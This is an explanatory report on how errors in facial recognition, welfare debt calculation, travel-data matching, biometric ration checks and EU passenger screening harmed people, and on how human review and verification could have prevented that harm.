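| Thompson, London | Matched him with his brother | The officers' own doubts, his documents and his brother's record | The identity check: officers continued despite the evidence |
| Green, San Francisco | Read a 3 as a 7 | The plate and model of the car | The message and the approach: each team relied on the other to verify the plate |
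| Allen, Baltimore County | Took a crisp packet for a gun | The reviewers' finding that there was no weapon | The message: the cancellation didn't stop the response |

In each case, someone had the information needed to prevent or end the stop, or could easily have obtained it. A better algorithm would have made these errors less likely, but the same weaknesses would have remained when the next error occurred.

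San Francisco's problem calls for a simple change to the message. Alerts could be labeled "not verified" until a named officer confirms the match, and the officer making the stop could be required to read the plate aloud first. Anyone listening would then know which check was missing.

The failure in Baltimore County is harder to fix because the alert passed from the software to the principal, then to the school officer, then to the police. A cancellation shown only in the software may never reach people who heard about the alert by telephone. Anyone who passes on an alert therefore needs to pass on its cancellation too, and the police dispatcher should contact the reviewers again before officers arrive.

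London's officers needed a rule for when to end the check. For example, the force could require a supervisor to decide after five minutes whether any evidence besides the alert justified keeping the person there, and require officers to let the person go if none did. Officers would then sometimes release a wanted man with convincing false documents, so they should still be able to compare his answers with the record during those five minutes.

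### How a short error can do lasting harm

All three stops probably lasted less than an hour, so T in the model of expected harm was tiny, and almost all the harm was in f, the part that nobody can undo. Once officers have pointed guns at someone, cutting the stop from 20 minutes to five removes little of that harm.

Using force also adds a small risk that someone will be killed. Suppose officers make 1,000 mistaken armed stops. The typical stop might last ten minutes and end with an apology, but in one of them a frightened person reaches for a phone and an officer shoots and kills them. A police force that judged its alert system by the typical length of a stop would miss most of the expected harm.

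The alert itself can raise this risk, because officers who expect a car thief or an armed pupil arrive prepared for danger and may read confusion or slow movement as resistance. The force they use should therefore depend on how well someone has verified the alert, as well as how serious the suspected offence is. An officer who hasn't read the plate has much weaker grounds for drawing a gun than one who has.

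People who want to complain may also have little time, because the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* tells forces to delete false alerts as soon as possible and within 31 days. Officers could tell everyone they stop by mistake how to ask for a copy of the pictures before the force deletes them.

### What a missed alert can cost

Officers who reject a correct alert, or respond too slowly, can also cause serious harm. The College of Policing warns forces that they may have a legal duty to protect life when an alert shows that someone poses a real and immediate threat. Before switching on the cameras, forces should therefore make sure they have enough officers to respond in time.

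At London's Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, an alert led to the arrest of a man whom the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. In Lewisham that July, another alert led officers to a registered sex offender who was using an app that hid his internet history, in breach of a court order. He was jailed. If operators had dismissed these alerts, both men would probably have walked away, and the force might never have learned of the mistake.

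Failure to detect a weapon can be fatal within minutes. In January 2025, Omnilert's software didn't detect the gun that a pupil used to kill another pupil at Antioch High School in Nashville, so reviewers had no alert to check. School officials said the gunman was too far from the cameras for the system to recognise the weapon.

The harm from waiting depends on what the alert is about. Officers can read a number plate in seconds while they keep following the car. A wanted person who disappears into a crowd may pass another camera next week, so losing them matters less unless they are an immediate danger to someone. If a pupil really has a gun, even a minute's delay could lead to deaths.

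However, police can set off before the review is finished. Suppose a school district receives 500 weapon alerts a year and one involves a real gun. If officers wait a minute for reviewers to check each alert, they reach the real gun a minute later. If they leave immediately and take five minutes to arrive, reviewers still have that minute to check the picture and four more to call off the response. But this still sends police cars towards schools hundreds of times a year on false alarms, and it depends on a cancellation reaching every officer before any of them meets a pupil.

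## Police face searches made after the event

A detective who finds a possible match in a database usually has time to look up an address or call an employer before an arrest. Even so, police have arrested people whom such checks would probably have cleared.

### From a poor image to a list of lookalikes

The pictures come from street cameras, phones and social media, and many are blurred or show the face at a bad angle. British forces compare them with custody photographs in the Police National Database, which they have been able to search by face since 2013. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of laboratory tests on the search software gives the size of the collection as about 19 million images. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, counts over 16.5 million facial records.

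As in the Metropolitan Police's searches, a trained user picks any possible match from the software's list of similar faces, and an investigating officer then reviews that choice. The Home Office treats the result as intelligence, a lead that needs other evidence before anyone acts on it.

Police already have a reason to look for everyone on a live watchlist. If the system matches a passer-by to a wanted man, officers can check the passer-by's name and fingerprints to see whether the match is right. A database search, by contrast, starts without a name, and checking the identity of the person it produces only proves that he is the person in the custody photograph. To learn whether he is also the person in the recording, officers need evidence of where he was at the time, or something else that links him to the crime.

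The database also has over 1,200 times as many images as an average London watchlist, so some faces in it may closely resemble the culprit even if the culprit's photograph isn't there. The Home Office's reported success rate of over 99% applies only to searches for people in the database, so it doesn't measure how likely a particular match is to be right.

In an invented example, police make 1,000 searches. Users pick the right face 70% of the time when the culprit is in the database, and wrongly accept a lookalike 20% of the time when the culprit isn't.

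| | Culprit in the database in 500 searches | Culprit in the database in 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct leads | 350 | 70 |
| Wrong leads | 100 | 180 |
| Share of leads that are wrong | 22% | 72% |

The software and the users are equally good in both columns. An officer can't tell from a list of similar faces whether the culprit is in the database, so a convincing match may be someone else who looks like the culprit.

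The published figures don't show how often leads are wrong. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, reports 291,341 British searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The Metropolitan Police passed on a match for about 41% of its searches in early 2025. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) reports 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or 2%. These organisations probably counted different things, ranging from any face the software returned to a match somebody had confirmed.

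The *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without the software and typically minutes with it. A force that saves two weeks on identifying someone has time to spend an afternoon on enquiries about that person.

### Why a line-up may add little

Police sometimes test a match by showing a witness the candidate's photograph among several others. This does not independently confirm the match, because the software selected the candidate for looking like the culprit, while the other people in the line-up usually fit only a general description. An honest witness who remembers the culprit well may therefore pick an innocent candidate because of the same resemblance.

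Suppose officers think there is a 50% chance that their suspect is guilty. A witness would pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time and an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the culprit 10% of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the chance of guilt rises to 88%. But if the suspect came from a database search, an innocent suspect may be a close lookalike, whom the witness might pick 50% of the time. In that case, the same choice raises the chance of guilt to only 58%. These figures are invented, but the effect can occur even with a careful witness and a well-run line-up.

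Using other close lookalikes in the line-up would make it fairer, but the line-up still couldn't replace evidence from outside the pictures, such as a fingerprint or a phone record. Officers should look for that evidence before they involve a witness.

After someone stole watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018, a face search matched a still from the shop's recording with an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. A security contractor then picked him out of six photographs, but she had only watched the recording, so she was comparing much the same pictures as the software. Police had 15 months to find out where Williams was at the time of the theft before they arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

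### Alvi Choudhury and the burglary in Milton Keynes

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the home in Southampton that he shares with his parents. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police had matched him with footage of a suspect in a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away (80 miles according to People of Color in Tech, 2026). Choudhury had never visited the city.

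| Stage | What officers could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The match | His custody photograph was over four years older than the burglary | Officers decided that he matched the man in the footage |
| Before the arrest | He lived far away and had no convictions | Thames Valley Police asked Hampshire officers to arrest him |
| At his door | He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary | Officers handcuffed him and took him into custody |
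| In custody | They could compare his face with the footage | Officers released him at 2 a.m., after nearly ten hours |

Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, calls the distance, the old photograph and the lack of convictions red flags. As Choudhury's solicitor, Gould has an interest in the case, but together these were good reasons to look for other evidence before an arrest. Neither distance nor a clean record proves innocence, since burglars travel and some have never been caught. The work meetings were stronger evidence, and a call to Choudhury's employer might have confirmed them.

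The photograph's age may explain part of the mistake. It came from 2021, when Choudhury was about 21, and could have looked more like the burglar than he did at 26. He says the man in the footage looked about 18 and had no beard. Choudhury also says the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him told him they knew he wasn't the suspect after comparing the pictures.

Thames Valley Police apologised for Choudhury's distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. It said that officers had made their own visual assessment after the search and that racial profiling hadn't influenced them. This assessment was a human review of the match, but it relied on the same kind of evidence as the software. In its response to Choudhury's complaint, the force accepted that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest, but an officer saw no need to raise the case as a wider lesson because senior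 staff were already reviewing the technology.

Splitting the work between two forces may also have prolonged the error. Choudhury says Hampshire officers laughed when he asked whether the picture looked anything like him. If they could see the difference, they needed a quick way to question the request with Thames Valley Police. As with the misread number plate in San Francisco, officers who act on somebody else's match may assume it has already been fully checked.

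Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept his photograph. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* notes that a judge had ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they released without charge. Officers have now taken a second photograph of Choudhury, and he fears it will lead to more wrong matches.

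### Jalil Richardson's 86 days in custody

Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in custody in two American states after a face search, although time cards recorded him at work when the crime happened.

Whatever the quality of the crime scene picture, police could have asked where he worked and requested that day's records before arresting him. A time card isn't conclusive, because a colleague can clock in for someone else, but a manager, another worker or a workplace camera might have confirmed whether he was there.

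The same evidence remained useful every day he was in custody. But it can take a long time for a court to hear an alibi, particularly when a case involves two states. When one American state hands a suspect to another, the court normally considers whether he is the person named in the warrant, not whether he committed the crime. A man wrongly named by a face search will pass that check. Someone with the power to withdraw the case therefore has to examine the alibi before the transfer.

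Choudhury and Richardson lost far more time than the people London officers briefly stopped after recent false live alerts. In the model of expected harm, a slower search can increase T as well as f. An arrest brings in custody staff, lawyers and courts, and each may wait for someone else to check the match.

### What the inspectors found in England and Wales

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) published a report on police face searches made after the event in November 2026. Its inspectors had visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency that spring. In the accompanying statement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS says the searches can be valuable and proportionate and can reduce the need to publish suspects' pictures, but that police must do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

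According to the report passages in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, some investigators didn't know that results were "intelligence rather than evidence", though experienced investigators generally understood the limits better. The inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. These cases are direct evidence that officers skip the required checks, but the inspectors visited only seven forces, so their findings can't show how often it happens nationally.

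Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that less experienced investigators were more likely to request searches, so the most frequent users may have had the weakest understanding of the technology. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for identification evidence. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users responded, so the results may not reflect what the others knew.

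Record-keeping was also poor, and a force can't find its own mistakes without a record of what followed each match. Big Brother Watch interprets the report as showing that police don't log their use of the technology, so someone could become a suspect without any record of the reason. The inspectorate had national totals, so police do count searches, but Biometric Update reports that records were inconsistent and that forces often lacked the information to judge how much the searches helped.

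National rules require forces to audit 1% of their search records. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, show how they responded:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

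These figures add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales, so only 12 appear to have met the minimum. Most forces didn't complete the audit, even though it doesn't have to happen within seconds.

The data protection regulator found a similar weakness when it audited five forces, which complied better in live use than in later searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Greater Manchester Police received only "limited" assurance for its later searches because it had no policy on using the national database for them and hadn't defined who was responsible. Public attention to live cameras may have encouraged forces to write clearer rules for live use.

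Amanda Blakeman, the police chiefs' lead for the database, replied that police were already strengthening training and oversight. She agreed that matches are leads that investigators must check further. The inspectorate, HMICFRS, made 16 recommendations, including written policies in every force by mid-2027. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) describes its earlier recommendation that officers search relevant databases before closing an investigation. Following that advice would produce more leads, including wrong ones, and require more staff to check them.

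### Different error rates for different groups

In the tests the Home Office commissioned, the national software returned false positives at certain settings for 5.5% of Black faces, 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white faces. Gould also cites rates of 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76. Choudhury belonged to two of the groups with high rates. The National Physical Laboratory's test database was about a hundredth the size of the real one, so the rates in police use may differ.

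After these results, the police chiefs' council raised the threshold. This reduced false positives but also successful matches. In November 2024, the council lowered the threshold after forces complained. The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the decision would best protect the public from people who could cause harm, and that reissued guidance and training would guard against the bias. Police and crime commissioners criticised the "in-built bias" in a statement (APCC, 2025). They said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this to luck.

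The inspectors couldn't establish with certainty whether bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Bias is hard to prove in a single case because a fair system can also return the wrong face. If the test rates applied in practice, about 99 of every 100 false positives for Asian people would not occur if the system had the same false positive rate for them as for white people. Human review can make up for this difference only if officers catch the extra errors, and the officers in Choudhury's case did not catch the error.

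The Home Office has bought a new algorithm and says police can use it at settings without significant differences between groups. That should reduce the number of wrong leads, but officers would still need to check where the remaining suspects were at the time of the crime.

### Detroit's settlement and the fall in searches

Williams sued Detroit, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone based solely on a face search or a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they show that person's photograph to a witness. The city also agreed to train officers and to review past cases in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

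These rules require officers to find other evidence before they take the next step, which goes further than a general instruction to treat matches as leads. They also prevent a match from appearing twice in the file, once as a search result and again as a witness's choice.

Detroit police made 100 face searches in 2023 and nine in 2025. If the risk of a wrong match in each search stayed the same, far fewer innocent people would have become suspects. The fall also suggests that investigators no longer treat a search as routine.

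The fall in searches doesn't show that officers now check matches more carefully, and nine searches are too few to measure that. Even if none of the nine led to a wrongful arrest, the risk could be as high as 28% per search (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The fall also doesn't show how many crimes went unsolved because police didn't search.

The settlement may not have caused the whole fall either. Detroit had already tightened its rules in August 2023, after Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking, sued over the arrest. The number of crimes with usable pictures may also have changed. A comparison with similar cities would help separate these causes, as would a record of every search request that supervisors refused.

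### Other explanations for the wrongful arrests

In the Williams and Choudhury cases, officers had time to check the match but didn't obtain the evidence that would have cleared the suspect. Several features of database searches could also explain wrong arrests.

Poorer images are one possible explanation. Police choose where to put a live camera but have no control over the angle of a shop's recording. Poor pictures produce more wrong matches and are also harder for people to compare. They may explain why the software matched the wrong man, but not why officers didn't call an employer. Officers have more reason to make such calls when the picture is poor.

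Larger databases produce closer lookalikes, so even a careful officer could accept a wrong match on appearance alone. This matters much less if the officer has to find independent evidence before an arrest, such as evidence that the suspect was in Milton Keynes on the day of the burglary.

Later searches could lead to more wrongful arrests than live alerts even if each search carried a smaller risk, because there are far more of them. British police make about 300,000 a year, while London's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025. None of the ten people falsely flagged in London that year was arrested, but with so few alerts, the risk of a wrongful arrest could still have been as high as about one in 690 per alert. The known cases therefore can't show whether a live alert or a later search is more likely to lead to a wrongful arrest.

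They also don't give an error rate. Wilding and Booth mention, besides Choudhury, a Black man who received damages from South Wales Police after he was wrongfully arrested in a case involving facial recognition and held for 13 hours. Big Brother Watch mentions a roofer from Harlesden whose case reached court. Such cases become public when someone complains, sues or talks to a journalist. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, as of November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from national database searches, and nobody knew how many people police had questioned after wrong matches.

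Careful checks are just as hard to count. If a detective calls an employer and drops the lead, there is no arrest and perhaps no record. The known cases show that having time to check doesn't guarantee that officers will, but they don't show how often officers use that time well.

Police could measure this with the audit they are already supposed to do, which would cover 3,000 searches a year at one per cent of 300,000. If forces chose the searches at random, auditors could record whether the user selected a face, what other evidence officers sought before acting and whether the person was the right one. Some outcomes would remain uncertain, because an unsolved case doesn't prove that the match was wrong. Auditors could still count the cases in which officers questioned or arrested someone on the resemblance alone.

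## Automated decisions on benefits, debts and border checks

A benefits agency that skips a check before a batch run can send the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people, while officers who skip one after a face search usually put one suspect at risk. Errors at a ration shop or a border mostly affect people one at a time, so it matters more whether someone can overrule the machine on the spot.

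### Robodebt's income averaging

Australians who receive benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for each fortnight depends on what they earned in it. The tax office records the total that each employer paid them over the year. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services used software to compare the two, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the software spread the annual total evenly over the fortnights. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that the "debt" came from the gap between this average and the earnings the person had reported.

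In this invented example with simplified rates, a student can receive A$500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$300. She claims for ten fortnights while she has no job. She then stops claiming and works for the other 16 fortnights of the tax year, earning A$26,000. Her earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights.

| For the ten fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
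|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct payment per fortnight | A$500 | A$150 |
| Correct total | A$5,000 | A$1,500 |
| Debt | None | A$3,500 |

The student reported her earnings honestly and owes nothing. The software calculated a false debt by assigning her later wages to months when she earned nothing.

Averaging can also go wrong for someone who claims all year. If a person earns A$2,600 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, the rules in this example take away one payment. The software would assign A$1,300 to each fortnight and take away both payments.

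Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the royal commission into it, writes on Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. He considers it a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A mismatch between the two figures was still a fair reason to ask questions, since some people do under-report their earnings, but the department was wrong to treat it as proof of a debt.

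### What the department's staff had checked before

Before 2015, the department's compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of these mismatches a year. They could require an employer to hand over payroll records, which show what someone earned in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the department left this work to the recipients, and at the scheme's height it sent about 20,000 letters a week. If people didn't reply, or confirmed their annual total without breaking it down, the software averaged the total across fortnights.

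Officials who could demand the records had once done the checking, but the department had passed it to people who might no longer have them. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. So someone could need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. The department also had no reason to hurry, because spending another month checking a five-year-old debt would have done it very little harm.

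### Four years of warnings

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, before it ended in November 2019.

Government lawyers identified the fault in 2014, before the scheme began, when they warned that the law didn't allow officials to calculate debts in this way. Whiteford publicly warned about averaging in 2017. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging.

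Each tribunal decision cancelled only the debt under review. The department didn't appeal against the early rulings, so no higher court considered the averaging method, and other recipients were unlikely to hear about the rulings. Citron had described the same weakness in American benefit hearings. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. It then conceded that her debt was invalid.

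By then, some of the harm could not be undone. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its report, as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

The money came back in stages:

- In May 2020, the government promised to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people.
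- In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million in compensation.
- In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, after evidence from the royal commission had led the claimants to reopen the case.

Someone who paid a false debt in 2016 waited about four years for a refund and much longer for full compensation. According to SBS, the commission advised against a separate compensation scheme because it would be too complex to set up, and recommended higher benefit payments instead. Higher payments would help people who need benefits now, but not victims who have since found jobs. One welfare group told SBS that victims still needed compensation.

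### Child benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents must normally live in the UK, but they may not hear from HMRC between claiming for a newborn and the child's 16th birthday. A family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving payments for years. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office to search its travel records for claimants who seemed to have left the country for at least 12 weeks.

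Both departments knew that these records couldn't prove where somebody lived. Airlines submit them before departure, so they include people who then miss the flight. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes a mother whose record showed a flight she never checked in for because she was in hospital with sepsis. At first, the search covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry still appeared to be abroad.

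HMRC tested the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff first checked PAYE, the payroll tax system, and removed anyone who seemed to still have a UK job. They suspended payments to the rest immediately and asked for proof of residence. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares this pilot with the first full rollout, and Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave Parliament later results.

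| | Pilot, March to December 2024 | First rollout, August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Travel records searched | Last 12 months | Last five years |
| Payroll check | Before payments stopped | After payments stopped |
| Form for people who had travelled to Europe | 14 questions | 73 questions |
| Found eligible or cleared by the payroll check | 46% | 61% |
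| Eligible families whose payments stopped | 1,411 | About 14,400 |

Experienced staff weren't available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Operational, policy and analytical staff agreed to the move at a workshop in May 2025, without formally assessing the risk. HMRC had no single senior official in charge of the project who could have questioned the change.

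Nobody planned the change from 12 months of records to five years, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The Home Office flagged about the same share of claimants as in the pilot, so an alarm that responds only to an unusual number of flags would have missed the change. Staff who read a few dozen files might have spotted it, because some of the new matches made no sense, such as parents flagged for an absence that ended before the child was born.

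HMRC said it had not used automated decision-making, because staff decided to suspend each payment. But those staff no longer had the most useful evidence for identifying a false match. If they had little evidence besides the travel record, their approval added little to the automated match.

### Was the missing payroll check to blame?

The payroll check would have spared many families, but not most. When HMRC brought back a simplified version at the end of October, it cleared 5,327 of the suspended claims, or about 37% of the eligible families. The others probably had no job that the check could detect. Self-employed people, for example, don't appear in the payroll system.

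The pilot had already shown this weakness, since 39% of the 3,656 families whose payments HMRC suspended in 2024 turned out to be eligible. HMRC took the remaining 61% as support for suspending payments immediately, because its other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error in only half of cases. If the rollout had matched the pilot's results, about 8,000 eligible families would still have had their payments suspended.

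The larger mistake was to stop payments before asking families about their claims. HMRC could have written first and waited a month, as it has done since March 2026. Four more weeks of payments on the 9,300 claims it eventually found ineligible would have cost about £1 million if each family had one child, or £1.6 million if each had two, and HMRC could have tried to recover that money. Immediate suspension therefore protected a small part of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved, while 14,400 eligible families went without a payment.

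HMRC had described the effect on eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden". This left out the income they lost while collecting bank statements, tickets, and letters from a school and a doctor.

### How the errors grew and how HMRC corrected them

A slow start protects people only if the organisation waits for the results before speeding up. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then raised the pace from under 300 a week in early September to more than 5,000 a week in late October. But claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC had closed only about 240 cases by the time it sped up.

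By mid-October, calls from claimants, questions from MPs and press reports had made the problem clear. HMRC opened roughly 5,600 more enquiries with immediate suspension over the next two weeks before it stopped. A rule agreed beforehand, such as pausing once more than half of the first 500 completed cases were found to involve eligible claimants, would have given staff a reason to act sooner.

The correction was fairly quick once it began. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and the National Audit Office reports that HMRC had settled 76% of the eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. Families received backdated payments, but someone whose payments were suspended in August could still have waited three months, and a family with two children would have been about £346 short after eight weeks. HMRC couldn't calculate the average wait because it didn't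 keep data on how long it took to restart payments.

HMRC had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April 2026, an average of £63. When auditors looked at claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low number of complaints and compensation payments. These figures are weak evidence of how families fared, because people had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation, and many parents may have been content to get their benefit back.

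The early results were also misleading. At the end of November, HMRC had found only 8% of closed cases ineligible, but by July 2026 the figure was 39%. Eligible parents had a strong reason to reply quickly, while people who had left the country often didn't reply at all. This may help explain why The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported more than 17,000 wrongly suspended families, higher than the later count.

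The final split between eligible and ineligible people is uncertain in both directions. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't respond, some of whom may have been eligible, and it changed about 300 decisions after people asked it to reconsider. It also asked for less proof by telephone, so it may have accepted some people who had moved away.

In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families under investigation, or 90%, were eligible. Many people there fly out and return through Dublin and across the land border, which the travel records don't cover. A separate sample of 30 Northern Irish cases before the rollout would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

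HMRC began again in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail records, and had a separate team check every case. By late July it had closed about 650 of nearly 4,100 new enquiries and found the family ineligible in almost half of those it closed. The share across all the new enquiries may be higher if eligible families are again the first to reply. Because the new process is slower, HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it once forecast, but it is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference.

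### Fingerprint checks at Indian ration shops

A family at an Indian ration shop needs this month's food, so it has less time to wait for a correction than a parent in Britain, whose payment may take weeks to restart. India's Public Distribution System sells grain to poor households at very low prices through licensed local dealers. Many shops now require a fingerprint check through Aadhaar, the national identity system. A household member gives the ration card number and places a finger on a reader, which sends the print to a central database. The database replies within seconds, and the dealer then hands over the grain.

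The fingerprint check is meant to stop leakage, which is grain that the government supplies but households never receive. A dealer could once record that a family had collected 25 kilograms and sell the grain elsewhere. Requiring the family's fingerprint makes it harder to fake a collection, but it doesn't prove how much grain the dealer handed over.

A match can fail because of worn fingertips, a dirty reader or a poor network connection. It can also fail because officials never linked the household's Aadhaar number to its ration card, in which case retrying will not help.

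Even where people can try again, retrying helps some much more than others. Suppose the fingerprint reader wrongly rejects most people 2% of the time, and the failures are independent. Fewer than one in 100,000 of them would fail three times in a row, but a bricklayer whose worn fingers fail 80% of the time would fail all three attempts on about half of his visits. The average failure rate does not show that the same people go home without food month after month.

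When a fingerprint check fails, the usual fallbacks are a different finger, another member of the household, or a code sent to a registered mobile phone. As a last resort, the dealer can record the sale by hand in an exception register. India's central government told states in 2017 not to refuse food because a fingerprint check had failed. But a household without a registered phone can't receive a code, and the dealer may say that manual sales aren't allowed.

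An easy manual route also gives a dishonest dealer a way around the fingerprint check. The state could limit this by calling a sample of households in the register to ask whether they received their grain. Families would get their food immediately, and officials could check later.

### What the Jharkhand study found

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied these checks in the eastern state of Jharkhand. The state introduced the fingerprint readers in randomly chosen subdistricts first, so the researchers could compare similar areas with and without them.

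The readers alone didn't reduce leakage. The average household received about as much grain as before but spent slightly more time and money collecting it. Households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their card before the study received about 10% less.

Leakage fell later, when the state started to use sales records from the fingerprint readers to decide how much grain to send. If the records showed that a dealer should still have unsold grain, the state sent less the next month. Many dealers had already sold that grain elsewhere, and some of them passed the shortage on to their customers, so households lost food because of a calculation about the shop even when their own fingerprints matched.

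This part of the result is less certain because the state introduced the new calculation everywhere at about the same time and the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group for it. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 million to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards in bulk between 2016 and 2018 to remove "ghost" households that didn't exist. The Wire reports that close to 88% of the deleted cards in the researchers' survey belonged to genuine households. That is a share of the deleted cards, not of all genuine cards, but it means most of the deletions surveyed were wrong. Officials could have sent someone to the address before cancelling a card, since one that had been on the list for years could safely stay there for another month.

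Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died in September 2017 after her family's ration card was cancelled because it wasn't linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she had starved, while the state government blamed malaria.

An earlier reform suggests that biometric checks needn't exclude people. In Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, the same researchers ran a randomised study of biometric smartcards for paying public-work wages and pensions. Payments became faster, leakage fell, and there was no sign that fewer people could use the programmes. Officials there had kept paying people who didn't have a card. The two states differed in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the fallback explains the different results, but it is a good reason to keep one. The first of five suggestions in Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar's review of both projects is to build in safeguards.

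### Screening air passengers before they arrive

EU countries screen air travellers early enough to check the results. Under a 2016 directive, airlines must send booking data, called passenger name records, to a national passenger information unit 24 to 48 hours before departure and again when the flight closes. The records can include the route, contact details, form of payment and travel companions.

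Software compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects. It can also apply criteria set in advance, such as a combination of route and booking pattern that smugglers often use. If a record matches, an officer in the unit reviews it and decides whether to send it to the police or another authority, which can then question the passenger on arrival.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, cites figures showing that in 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers for further examination and the units passed on 0.11%. Out of every million passengers, that is 5,900 flagged and 1,100 passed on, so human reviewers removed about 81% of the matches. At five minutes each, reviewing 5,900 matches would take around 490 hours.

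The Court of Justice of the European Union, citing the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), gives a similar figure for 2018 and 2019: at least five in six people identified by automated means proved to be false matches on individual review. The software works with data that nobody has verified, and a name alone may fit several people.

On these figures, the passenger software was wrong more often than HMRC's travel matching. About 39% of HMRC's matches led to a finding that the family was ineligible, while at most one in six passenger matches passed review. Yet the passenger system was less likely to disrupt the lives of people it wrongly flagged, because an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it.

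The removal rate is much better evidence that the check works than a record of reviewers approving everything, but it doesn't show that all the reviewers' decisions were right. Some of the 1,100 passengers were probably innocent too, and an officer may have dismissed somebody dangerous. The figures also don't show how often the software missed a wanted person.

### The EU court's requirements

The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the law that put this directive into effect in Belgium. In June 2022, the court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) explains that, with so many false matches, the suitability of the whole system depends essentially on proper human review. The ruling sets several conditions for that review:

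- An officer must review every match individually, whether it came from a database or from the preset criteria.
- The unit must give its officers clear and objective criteria, so that they treat similar passengers alike and can look for discrimination.
- The unit may not pass on a match if the review finds nothing that supports a reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to think that the result is discriminatory.
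- Staff must keep records of the review so that others can check whether it was lawful.
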